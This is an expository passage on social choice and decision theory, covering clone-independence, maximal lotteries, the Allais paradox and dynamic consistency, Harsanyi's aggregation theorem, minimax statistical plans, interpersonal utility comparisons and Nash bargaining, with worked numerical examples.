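Richer ballots can also avoid Arrow's result. If voters grade each option on a common scale, a group can rank the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades instead of rankings. But if "good" may mean something different to each voter, the grades provide no more comparable information than rankings do, and a similar impossibility returns.

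### How much protection from clones is enough

Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced independence of clones in the 1980s, found that among the well-known rules he examined, only single transferable vote (instant-runoff voting when there is one winner) satisfied it. As *Cloning in Elections* (2014) recounts, he then designed ranked pairs, which also elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Ranked pairs accepts majority victories in order from largest to smallest, except those that would complete a cycle.

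The condition has the same motivation as column duplication in decisions under ignorance, where splitting a state should not affect a bet. It is easier to defend than column duplication because it does not conflict with the Pareto condition. But it covers only exact clones. If one voter in a million ranks another option between B and B′, then B and B′ are no longer clones and the condition does not apply. Real duplicates are rarely exact. One example is the many paraphrases of one answer that a language model can produce, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) discuss in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

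Independence of clones also does not determine which clone should win. Suppose 12 voters rank two versions of a plan, A₁ and A₂, and two other plans, B and C.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A₁, A₂, B, C |
| 2 | A₂, A₁, B, C |
| 4 | B, A₂, A₁, C |
| 3 | C, A₂, A₁, B |

Instant-runoff voting eliminates A₂, then C, and elects A₁ over B by eight votes to four, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer A₂ to its clone A₁. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) describes a condition stronger than independence of clones, called composition consistency, that rules out this result. It requires a rule to give the same outcome whether it chooses among all the options at once or first treats each set of clones as a single option and then chooses within the winning set. In the example, the group {A₁, A₂} wins, and A₂ then beats A₁.

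### Merging electorates

Reinforcement is a consistency condition on voters instead of options. If two electorates vote separately on the same options and have at least one winner in common, exactly the common winners must win when the electorates merge. For example, if the eastern and western halves of a town both choose a library, the whole town should not choose a park. Otherwise, whoever draws the boundaries could decide the outcome by choosing whether to count the halves separately.

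A scoring rule awards a fixed number of points for each rank and elects the option with the most points. The Borda count and plurality voting are examples. All scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, because an option with the highest total in each of two electorates also has the highest total when they are combined. In 1975, Peyton Young proved that scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Continuity requires that if one electorate elects A alone, A also wins alone when enough copies of that electorate are added to any other group of voters.

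Continuity excludes, for instance, plurality voting with ties broken by Borda points. If A wins such a tie against B, one extra voter who ranks B first reverses the result, no matter how many times we copy the original electorate. The four axioms do not require higher ranks to earn more points, so a rule that elects the option with the most last places also satisfies them. Some further condition has to link the result to what voters want.

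Always electing the Condorcet winner when one exists conflicts with reinforcement. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved this in 1978, and an example with nine voters is enough to show it.

| Ranking | First electorate | Second electorate | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the first electorate, *a* beats *b* by two to one and *c* by three to zero, so *a* is the Condorcet winner. The second electorate is a Condorcet cycle, so anonymity and neutrality require a three-way tie. Since *a* is the only option that wins in both, reinforcement requires *a* to win the merged vote. But *b* is the Condorcet winner there, beating both *a* and *c* by five to four. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, report that with three options, nine is the smallest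 number of voters for which this conflict is unavoidable.

A defender of Condorcet winners can reply that the second electorate does not really agree with the first. Its members prefer *b* to *a* by four to two, which the three-way tie does not show. This reply is persuasive in this case, and it implies that the winners in two separate electorates are not enough to determine what the electorates would choose together.

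A rule that returns rankings instead of winners can keep more of this information. Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with voters on the most pairwise comparisons, satisfies versions of reinforcement and the Condorcet condition adapted to rankings.

### Maximal lotteries

Reinforcement also conflicts with independence of clones. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that no rule that returns a set of tied winners can satisfy both along with some mild conditions, such as rarely producing ties. The conflict remains if reinforcement is weakened to population consistency, which only requires the common winners to be among the merged electorate's winners. The rule that returns every option except those unanimously considered worse than another avoids the conflict, but only because it usually leaves many options tied.

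Brandl and colleagues resolve the conflict by letting a rule return lotteries. Let *m*(*x*, *y*) be the number of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery that gives each option *x* a probability *p*(*x*) is maximal if, for every option *y*,

Σₓ *p*(*x*) *m*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0.

An option drawn from the lottery does not lose to any fixed rival on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery selects that option with certainty. In a three-way cycle with equal majorities, each option has a probability of 1/3.

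Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency. If the same lottery is maximal in two electorates, the sum above is at least zero in both. Merging the electorates adds the margins, so the sum is still at least zero.

In the nine-voter example, the first electorate's only maximal lottery chooses *a* with certainty, while the second's gives each option probability 1/3. The electorates have no maximal lottery in common, so population consistency does not restrict the merged result, and *b* can win. The contradiction disappears because choosing *a* with certainty is not acceptable under the equal lottery, whereas *a* would be an acceptable winner in a three-way tie.

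Full reinforcement still fails in rare cases. If three voters form a cycle and three others have the reverse preferences, each group's only maximal lottery gives each of the three options probability 1/3. When the groups merge, all the margins are zero, so every lottery is maximal, not only the one the groups shared.

Under maximal lotteries, adding clones of an option doesn't change the other options' chances. Suppose three voters have the rankings *a* > *b* > *c*, *b* > *c* > *a* and *c* > *a* > *b*, and someone adds *b*′ just below *b* on every ballot. The Borda count previously gave a three-way tie but now elects *b*. The maximal lottery still gives *a*, *b* and *c* 1/3 each, and gives *b*′ nothing. The other options have the same margins against *b* as against *b*′, so only the total probability of *b* and *b*′ affects their chances. Between those two, *b* gets the whole share because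 every voter prefers it to *b*′.

Brandl and colleagues prove that returning all maximal lotteries is the only way to satisfy both population consistency and composition consistency, given conditions such as continuity and an unlimited supply of possible options. They describe an electorate by the share of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extend the result to electorates with a finite number of voters and weaken the continuity condition. Lottery voting, in which the top choice on a randomly drawn ballot wins, satisfies population consistency and independence of clones but violates composition consistency. Only the ballots that rank one of two clones first affect how probability is divided between them, so other voters' preferences between the clones have no effect.

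Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of contraction consistency. A maximal lottery stays maximal when options that had no chance of winning are removed, because it only has to do well against the options that remain. The rule therefore satisfies several kinds of consistency that conflict when a rule must return a set of winners. But it uses only majority margins, so it ignores any information about intensity in how a voter ranks intermediate options.

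The more obvious drawback of maximal lotteries is that they sometimes choose the winner by chance. Brandl and colleagues concede that using lotteries to choose a US president would be highly controversial, and suggest using them for less consequential, repeated decisions, such as where colleagues should have lunch. Chance plays a smaller role than under lottery voting, because maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner. In simulations with 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options and 59% of cases with 50 options. Because maximal lotteries always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, a permanent minority can never win a choice between two options, as it can under lottery voting.

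## Independence under risk and keeping to a plan

Lottery voting and maximal lotteries leave some decisions to chance, and most personal decisions also have uncertain results. A rule for such cases has to compare lotteries. When the probabilities are known, the standard rule is to maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in the 1940s from axioms on preferences between lotteries. If *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is the lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise, the axioms are:

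- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- Continuity: if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- Independence: *A* is at least as good as *B* if and only if *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is at least as good as *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, for every *C* and every *p* above zero.

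Adding independence to the other axioms leaves only expected utility, ruling out alternatives such as ranking lotteries by their average payoff minus a penalty for spread. Suppose the possible prizes are $5 million, $1 million and nothing. By continuity, $1 million is as good as some chance of $5 million, say 90%, with nothing otherwise. Independence lets us substitute that chance for the $1 million in any lottery. A lottery with a 20% chance of $5 million and a 30% chance of $1 million is then as good as a 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 47% chance of $5 million. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best prize, and a larger chance is better. That chance is the lottery's expected utility if the three prizes have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.

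Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence when no probabilities are given. If two options have the same result in some event, their ranking must not depend on what that result is. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green". Adding green to both bets reverses their preference, which violates the principle because the two bets in each pair have the same result if a green ball is drawn. In both pairs, these people prefer the bet with known chances.

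### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais found in 1953 that people also violate independence when they know all the probabilities. An official draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the options pay as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | 0 | $5 million | 0 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |

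Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. Let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of the prizes. If people maximize expected utility, preferring L2 to L1 means that

*u*(1) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(1) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5).

Preferring L3 to L4 means that

0.90*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) gives

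0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1).

The two results contradict each other for any utilities. Someone who values a second million much less than the first can prefer L2 to L1, but must then also prefer L4 to L3.

To see the violation of independence, let *G* be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. L1 and L3 each contain an 11% chance of *G*, and L2 and L4 each contain an 11% chance of a sure $1 million. The remaining 89% is the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4.

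In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) describe two common explanations. People may want to avoid the regret of getting nothing when they could have had a guaranteed million. They may also care more about eliminating a 1% risk of getting nothing than about reducing a larger risk by one percentage point. Neither motive is obviously foolish, so defending independence takes more than pointing out that only one ticket will be drawn.

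### The argument from plans

The main further argument for independence concerns plans that a person carries out in stages, and it has three premises:

- Dynamic consistency: a plan that was best at the start is still best after some of the chance events in it have happened. Time consistency is the similar condition for rewards at different dates.
- Ignoring dead branches: a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what might have happened earlier.
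- Reduction: a plan is exactly as good as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities.

Suppose Ann prefers *A* to *B*. With probability *p* she will get to choose between them, and otherwise she will receive *C*. If she reaches the choice and ignores the fact that she could have received *C*, she takes *A*. Dynamic consistency then requires that, at the start, she preferred the plan to take *A* to the plan to take *B*. Under reduction, these plans are as good as the lotteries *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* and *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*. She therefore prefers the first lottery, as independence requires.

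Economists usually call the premise about dead branches "consequentialism" and associate it with Peter Hammond, though he divides the argument differently. In his abstracts, reprinted in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, behaviour is consequentialist if the shape of the decision tree does not affect which of the achievable consequences a person chooses. This condition covers reduction. A separate condition, consistency in subtrees, requires the person to treat the rest of the tree as a problem in its own right. Hammond uses these conditions to derive a preference ordering that satisfies independence, and adds continuity to get expected utility.

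We can turn the Allais choices into such a tree by letting Ann learn whether her ticket is numbered 12 to 100 before she chooses. If it isn't, she chooses between *G* and a sure $1 million. She faces this choice whether tickets 12 to 100 would have paid $1 million, as in L1 and L2, or nothing, as in L3 and L4. If she ignores dead branches, she must choose the same way in both cases. She then abandons a plan to follow L3 if she takes the million, or a plan to follow L2 if she takes *G*.

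Changing plans can cost money. Suppose Ann holds L4 and pays $1 to exchange it for L3, which she prefers. If the official then announces that the ticket is between 1 and 11, she prefers the sure million to *G*, so she pays another dollar to switch back. She ends up with L4's prize minus $2 in that case, and L4's prize minus $1 if the ticket is 12 or higher, so she would have done better to keep L4 whatever the ticket.

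She loses money only because she doesn't look ahead. Bradley and Stefánsson contrast such a "myopic" person with two others, neither of whom pays twice. A sophisticated person predicts her later choices and treats them as fixed, so she would see that she wouldn't follow through on L3, and would keep L4. A resolute person follows the original plan and takes *G*. The possible loss therefore doesn't prove that violating independence is irrational, and the argument depends on how plausible its premises are.

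### Counting risks already run

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects the premise that people should ignore dead branches. In his view, a risk that someone has run can reasonably affect what they want next even if nothing came of it, just as a meal they have eaten can. At each choice, they should add the dead branches back in and rank the complete lotteries as they did at the start. Ann then takes the million if she has just missed an 89% chance of $1 million, and *G* if the other tickets would have paid nothing. She always carries out her plan, so nobody can charge her for changing it.

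This reply shows that violating independence does not require inconsistent plans, but it doesn't explain why the missed chance should matter to Ann. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, taking the sure million removes all risk and regret whether or not she just missed a chance of winning. If she wants to avoid risk and regret, she should take the million in both cases.

They would give up reduction instead. Ann can then prefer L3 when she must choose before the draw, but plan from the start to take the million if she will learn more before choosing. Her preferences depend on when she gets the news, which Bradley and Stefánsson consider natural for someone who dislikes risk or regret. They say that treating this as evidence of irrationality begs the question. That reply seems fair, but their view has a real drawback, because whoever decides when to announce the first result can influence Ann's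 choice without changing any prize or probability.

Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, found another difficulty for Machina. Under his version of dynamic consistency, preferences that vary smoothly with the probabilities become arbitrarily close to expected utility after an unlikely event. Suppose Ann has reached a point that had one chance in a million of occurring. Once the dead branches are added back in, her choice changes the complete lottery only slightly, and a smooth function is almost linear over very small changes. Everyone's present situation results from many unlikely events, so people who counted every past risk should hardly ever show the Allais pattern. A follower of Machina must therefore explain why the relevant tree starts at a recent point, such as this morning, rather than at birth.

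### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Independence has even stronger implications for groups. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that the following assumptions force a group to add up its members' utilities. Each member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

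*W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

If the group must also prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive. The theorem does not determine how large they are.

For a group of two, Ann and Ben, the argument runs roughly as follows. The indifference condition means that the group's value for a lottery depends only on Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. A fair coin toss between outcomes with utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each of them an expected utility of ½. Because the group's preferences have an expected utility form, the value of (½, ½) must be halfway between the values of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same is true for every other mixture, and only a weighted sum has this property. The group must therefore also be indifferent between this toss and one that gives them both 1 or both 0, although the second toss never leaves them unequal.

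Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem gives no weight to fair chances. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to an indivisible good, and the outcome is equally good whichever of them gets it. Under independence, the two outcomes remain equally good when each is mixed in equal proportions with "Ann gets it". One mixture gives the good to Ann for certain, and the other is a fair coin toss between Ann and Ben. The toss must therefore be exactly as good as giving the good to Ann outright. Many people think the toss is better because it is fairer, and the same judgment causes trouble for original position arguments.

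Bradley and Stefánsson explain this judgment by supposing that chances have diminishing marginal value. If a 50% chance of the good is worth 0.6 to each person and getting it for certain is worth 1, the toss is worth 1.2 in total and giving the good to Ann is worth 1.

They also describe a case with three people that makes the conflict more serious. We can give a good to Carla, or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets it and charge the winner a small fee. However the coin lands, the result is slightly worse than giving the good to Carla. Someone who cares enough about spreading the chances will still prefer the toss. If outcomes record only who gets how much, this preference violates dominance as well as independence, and dominance is much harder to give up.

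Harsanyi's defence was that people who decide for others should meet at least the same standards of rationality as people who decide for themselves. He also saw no moral value in holding an official lottery when accidents of birth and circumstance had already served as an unofficial one. A defender can add that coin tosses prevent favouritism and resentment, and that expected utility can count these benefits because they affect people's welfare.

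The point about favouritism explains much of the appeal of coin tosses in public life, but not why an impartial person acting in secret might still want to toss a coin. The unofficial lottery is also a weak substitute for a coin toss, since nobody knows whether it gave Ann and Ben equal chances.

### One treat and two children

Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children shows how fairness, independence and dynamic consistency conflict. The mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. The coin lands in her son's favour. Her daughter then points out that before the toss, their mother preferred tossing a coin to giving him the treat, and that their mother can still do either. If the mother ignores outcomes that are no longer possible, she should toss again. The same argument applies after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat.

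Given reduction, the mother cannot prefer a toss, be dynamically consistent and ignore dead branches all at once. If she prefers the toss and ignores dead branches, she fails to carry out her plan. If she ignores dead branches and always carries out her plans, independence follows, so the toss cannot be better than giving the treat outright. She can keep both her preference and her plan by taking the first toss into account, as most parents would by telling the daughter that she has had her chance.

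Bradley and Stefánsson agree with this answer, though they reject the corresponding answer to Allais. A first toss matters to fairness in a way that a missed prize does not to regret. If the mother tosses again only when her son wins, her daughter's overall chance rises to three-quarters and his falls to one-quarter. They also mention the view that the son owns the treat once he has won the toss. A sophisticated mother who ignored the past would predict that she would not honour the result, so she would not toss a coin. Bradley and Stefánsson think this underestimates people, who regularly use coins successfully.

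The mother also has a reason to avoid information, because she must assign heads and tails before she knows how the coin landed. She may still have consistent beliefs about probabilities. *Subjective Probability without Monotonicity*, whose subtitle mentions "Machina's Mom", shows that people can have such beliefs while their preferences between lotteries violate independence.

### Writing fairness into the outcomes

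A different response keeps independence by describing the outcomes more fully. "The son gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the son gets the treat because his mother chose him" can then have different utilities. Independence no longer requires the mother to value the toss and an outright gift equally, because they lead to different outcomes. She also has a reason to honour the result, since a second toss would not produce the fair outcome. She can still claim to ignore dead branches, because everything she cares about in the past is now part of the outcome.

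According to a summary of Hammond's argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, anything that ought to affect a decision must count as a consequence, including regret and the decision process itself. But this rule can excuse almost any violation of independence. In the Allais choices, getting nothing from L1 can be redescribed as "nothing, after turning down a sure million". Its utility then differs from the *u*(0) of the other options, and the contradiction disappears. Independence rules out nothing if every difference between two situations can count as a difference in outcome.

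Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) develop this approach in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, where outcomes record both what happened and what would have happened under each alternative. They prove that preferences based on regret or on avoiding harm can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for these fuller outcomes, even when they violate the axioms for ordinary ones.

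One of their examples is a simpler version of the Allais choices. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. A formula by David Bell produces this pattern by adding 1 − e^(−λ(*y* − *y*′)) to the money received, where *y* is the payoff of the chosen option and *y*′ is what the other would have paid. But with λ = 0.003, the formula makes getting nothing about 20 times as painful when the other option would have paid $4,000 as when it would have paid $3,000, and it is hard to believe that regret rises so steeply.

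The axioms also don't separate sensible utility functions from absurd ones. Koch and colleagues discuss a critic's example of Russian roulette, in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. The utility function assigns 1 to surviving with the more dangerous gun and 1/2 to surviving with the safer one, but only if the other gun would have killed. Otherwise it assigns 0. If the guns' outcomes are independent, the more dangerous gun has an expected utility of 5/42 and the safer one 3/42.

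Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense for a judge deciding whether to require bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of about 14% of defendants but cause the rearrest of another 12% or so. A judge may reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes. This defends the utility function well in the bail case, but the judgment that the function is reasonable for bail and not for roulette does not come from the axioms.

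The fuller descriptions also require people to rank lotteries they could never face. For example, the axioms cover a lottery that yields "the treat after a fair toss" with certainty, which would require a fair toss whose result was never in doubt. Those who write fairness into the outcomes should say in advance which differences between outcomes count. Independence then restricts choices again, but much of the disagreement is then about which differences should count.

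### Statistical plans that people would abandon

Statisticians often choose a plan before they see the data. Under a minimax rule, they choose the plan with the best worst case, as judged at that stage. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that following such a plan can mean taking a poor action once the data arrive.

Suppose doctors compare an old and a new treatment in a trial that assigns patients by coin toss. Each treatment either succeeds or fails. The minimax regret rule subtracts each treatment's failures from its successes and chooses the treatment with the larger difference. If the old treatment succeeds for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100, the differences are 100 and 98. The rule chooses the old treatment, even though it succeeded 55% of the time and the new one succeeded 99% of the time.

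Coin tosses would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly, so this dataset hardly affects the average performance that the rule optimizes. That gives little reassurance to a doctor who has to act on this dataset. Lim and Park look for beliefs that would justify carrying out the plan. A minimax rule is usually the best plan for someone with a particular "least favorable" prior, meaning a distribution over the unknown facts that makes the problem as hard as possible. Here, every such prior assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points. The difference estimated from the data is 44 points, with a standard error of less than 2.

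Lim and Park also apply the rule to an experiment in Saudi Arabia, in which researchers told some men how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received this information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. The rule recommends withholding the information, because sign-ups minus non-sign-ups is −16 with it and −14 without it. Yet the benefit of the information is significant at the 5% level in a standard one-sided test. The rule recommended withholding the information despite a significant benefit in 18 subgroups, but in 16 of them the benefit was significant only at the 10% level. Lim and Park searched many overlapping subgroups, so the count is poor evidence of how often this happens.

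Minimax regret can even give relevant evidence no weight. Suppose two studies estimate a policy's effect, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in the target population is within 2 of the effect in the first study's population and within 1 of the effect in the second's. The minimax-regret decision then depends only on the second study. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the policy is rejected, although a cautious lower limit on its effect based on the first study alone is 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04.

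Lim and Park's alternative applies the worst case after the data arrive. It chooses the plan δ that minimizes

E_μ[max over π in *Q*_z of the expected regret of δ(*z*) under π].

Here *z* is the dataset, δ(*z*) is the action the plan assigns to it, and *Q*_z is the set of beliefs the decision maker will consider after seeing it, such as all beliefs that place the truth inside a confidence interval. μ gives the probability of each dataset. Because the criterion evaluates each dataset separately, the plan that is best at the start is still best when the data arrive. In the treatment example, a confidence interval centred on the estimated difference leads the decision maker to choose the treatment with the higher success rate.

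The criterion assumes that people can assign probabilities to the possible data, but not that they have a prior over the underlying facts. Lim and Park think this is often realistic. A development economist may know what results to expect from a study of cash transfers without having a prior over every way the transfers could affect people. If all plans are available, μ doesn't affect which action is best for a given dataset. The criterion also requires people to decide in advance which beliefs they will consider for each dataset, and these beliefs don't have to come from updating a prior.

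Lim and Park also give axioms for a version based on payoffs instead of regret. Preferences must follow expected utility for options whose payoffs depend only on the data. The comparison of two actions for one dataset must not depend on what the plan does for other datasets, which is the sure-thing principle applied to the data. When facts remain unknown after the data arrive, people maximize their worst expected payoff over them, so the principle can fail there. The regret-based version also violates contraction consistency, as minimax regret does.

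This compromise keeps independence where the argument from plans applies, since people will learn the data before they act but may never learn the remaining facts. It gives up the original guarantee about the worst case before the data arrive. Consistency alone doesn't make the plan good, because a person who always considered the same absurd set of beliefs would be just as consistent.

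## Changing the units of utility

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group should rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the theorem leaves the weights open because utility has no natural unit. If a function *u* represents someone's preferences between lotteries, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Only the features that all these versions share are information about the person. For example, if going from a bus pass to a bicycle is twice as big a gain for Ann as going from nothing to a bus pass, this is true on all of her scales. But whether Ann gains more from a bicycle than Ben does can depend on which scale is used for each of them.

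Suppose outcome X gives Ann and Ben utilities of (4, 4) and outcome Y gives them (9, 1).

| Utilities | X | Y | Higher sum | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 4) | (9, 1) | Y, by 10 to 8 | X, by 16 to 9 |
| Ben's tripled | (4, 12) | (9, 3) | X, by 16 to 12 | X, by 48 to 27 |
| Ben's increased by 10 | (4, 14) | (9, 11) | Y, by 20 to 18 | Y, by 99 to 56 |

Multiplying Ben's utilities by 3 triples both products and so keeps their order, but it can reverse the order of the sums. Adding 10 to each of Ben's utilities can reverse the order of the products but not that of the sums. Using the sum therefore requires a common unit for Ann and Ben, while using the product requires a meaningful zero for each of them.

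Requiring invariance under a change of scale treats any comparison the change can reverse as meaningless, or at least as one that should not count. An intermediate position is to assume that the relative size of people's units is partly known. If one unit of Ben's utility is worth *w* units of Ann's, the totals are 4 + 4*w* for X and 9 + *w* for Y, so Y is ahead whenever *w* is below 5/3. Someone who knows only that *w* lies between 1/2 and 3/2 can still choose Y. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) develops a theory of such cases.

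### Which comparisons lead to which rules

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, classify aggregation rules by the changes of scale that leave their rankings unaffected. The table combines their theorems with others from a survey by Blackorby and Bossert (2004), *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. It covers groups of three or more people with three or more options. Every rule in it ranks the options for all possible utilities, and ranks any two options only by people's utilities from those two, which is Arrow's independence condition restated for utilities. All the rules also satisfy a strong Pareto condition, under which an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.

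| Changes that must not matter | Meaningful comparisons between people | Further axioms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate unit and origin for each person | None | None | Dictatorship |
| A common unit, with a separate origin for each person | Gains and losses | Anonymity | Sum of utilities |
| The same increasing function applied to everyone | Levels | Anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Leximin |
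| A common unit and a common origin | Gains, losses and levels | Anonymity, separability, continuity | Sum of utilities |

Separability means that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking, however well off they are. Minimal equity excludes only leximax, which reverses leximin by giving absolute priority to the best-off. Continuity means that very small changes in utility cannot cause a jump in the ranking.

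The first result is Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem. Arrow allowed only rankings as input, and Sen showed that the theorem still holds with utilities, which also record the relative size of each person's gains. Comparing two gains takes at least three utilities, but independence restricts the rule to two per person. A change of unit and origin can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying by 20 and subtracting 80 turns 4 and 9 into 0 and 100. The rule can therefore use only the order of each person's two utilities, so Arrow's theorem applies and there must be a dictator.

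If gains and losses can be compared across people, Milnor's proof of Laplace's rule applies with people in place of states. Anonymity replaces symmetry between states, and the freedom to shift each person's origin replaces column linearity, so options with the same total utility are equally good.

Comparing only levels of utility has a more extreme effect. Suppose Ann is worse off than Ben under both of two options, which give them (2, 5) and (1, 9). If only levels count, we can replace 1, 2, 5 and 9 with any other four numbers in the same order, such as 1, 7, 8 and 9. The ranking of (2, 5) and (1, 9) must therefore match that of (7, 8) and (1, 9), although Ann's gain is now much larger than Ben's loss. So the rule must favour either the worse-off person in every conflict of this kind or the better-off person in every one. It cannot always rank the two options equally, because then (2, 5)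 and (1.5, 5) would both be as good as (1, 9), and the strong Pareto condition ranks (2, 5) above (1.5, 5).

Separability extends this result to larger groups, and minimal equity gives priority to the worse-off. Under leximin, any gain to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any losses to any number of better-off people, as long as they remain better off. Comparing levels does not by itself favour the worst-off. Blackorby and Bossert report that with anonymity, continuity and a weaker Pareto condition, the same invariance requirement allows any rule that ranks outcomes by the utility at one fixed position in the distribution, whether that is the worst-off, the middle or the best-off.

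The choice between utilitarianism and leximin depends on moral claims as well as on what we can measure. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider it most natural, once comparisons between people are possible at all, to allow comparisons of both gains and levels. Someone who knows that Ann is worse off than Ben and still requires the rule to ignore levels is making a moral claim. If both kinds of comparison are allowed, anonymity, separability and minimal equity leave only leximin and rules that follow the sum whenever the sums differ, and adding continuity excludes leximin.

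Even this invariance requirement excludes moderate views. A rule that gives some extra weight to the worse-off might add the square roots of utilities, which makes X and Y equally good, since 2 + 2 = 3 + 1. But if we add 1 to all four utilities, the totals become 4.47 for X and 4.58 for Y, so Y is better. The rule therefore requires a meaningful zero, such as the point at which a life is barely worth living. Roberts (2006) argues more generally that even when levels and differences are both comparable, the permitted rules cannot account for a range of distributional issues.

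A meaningful zero also makes it possible to avoid dictatorship. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that if everyone's utility is positive and has a fixed zero, the product rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions even if each person's utility has its own unit. He explains that fixing the zero makes proportional changes comparable between people. For example, moving from X to Y multiplies Ann's utility by 2.25 and divides Ben's by 4, whatever their units.

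### Nash's bargaining solution

In bargaining, the outcome without an agreement can serve as the zero. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, represents a negotiation between two people by the set *S* of utility pairs they can reach, including by agreeing to a lottery. A solution picks one point from every such set. Nash's axioms, including one that he builds into his definition of utility, are:

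- Pareto: no other point in *S* is better for both people.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the two people leaves *S* unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does the same to that person's utility at the solution and changes nothing else.
- Contraction consistency: if a set shrinks but still contains its solution, the solution stays the same.

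The only solution that satisfies them is the point with the highest product of utilities. To prove this, we can rescale both people's utilities so that this point becomes (1, 1). No point in *S* then has a sum above 2. If (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) did, *a* + *b* would be positive, and a lottery giving this point a small probability *ε* and (1, 1) otherwise would have the product

(1 + *εa*)(1 + *εb*) = 1 + *ε*(*a* + *b*) + *ε*²*ab*.

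For small enough *ε*, this is greater than 1, which contradicts the assumption that 1 is the highest product.

We can therefore enclose *S* in a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where utilities add up to 2. Symmetry and the Pareto axiom make (1, 1) the solution for the square. Since *S* lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), contraction consistency makes this the solution for *S* too. Scale invariance then lets us undo the rescaling.

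Nash illustrates the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so handing it over reduces their total gain from 18 to 17. But Bill's gain falls from 14 to 12 while Jack's rises from 4 to 5, which raises the product of their gains from 56 to 60.

### Replacing contraction consistency

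*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces contraction consistency with monotonicity and derives a different solution. Under this axiom, if new agreements become possible and the other person's best possible payoff stays the same, you must not end up worse off. The solution gives each person the same fraction of their best possible payoff, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

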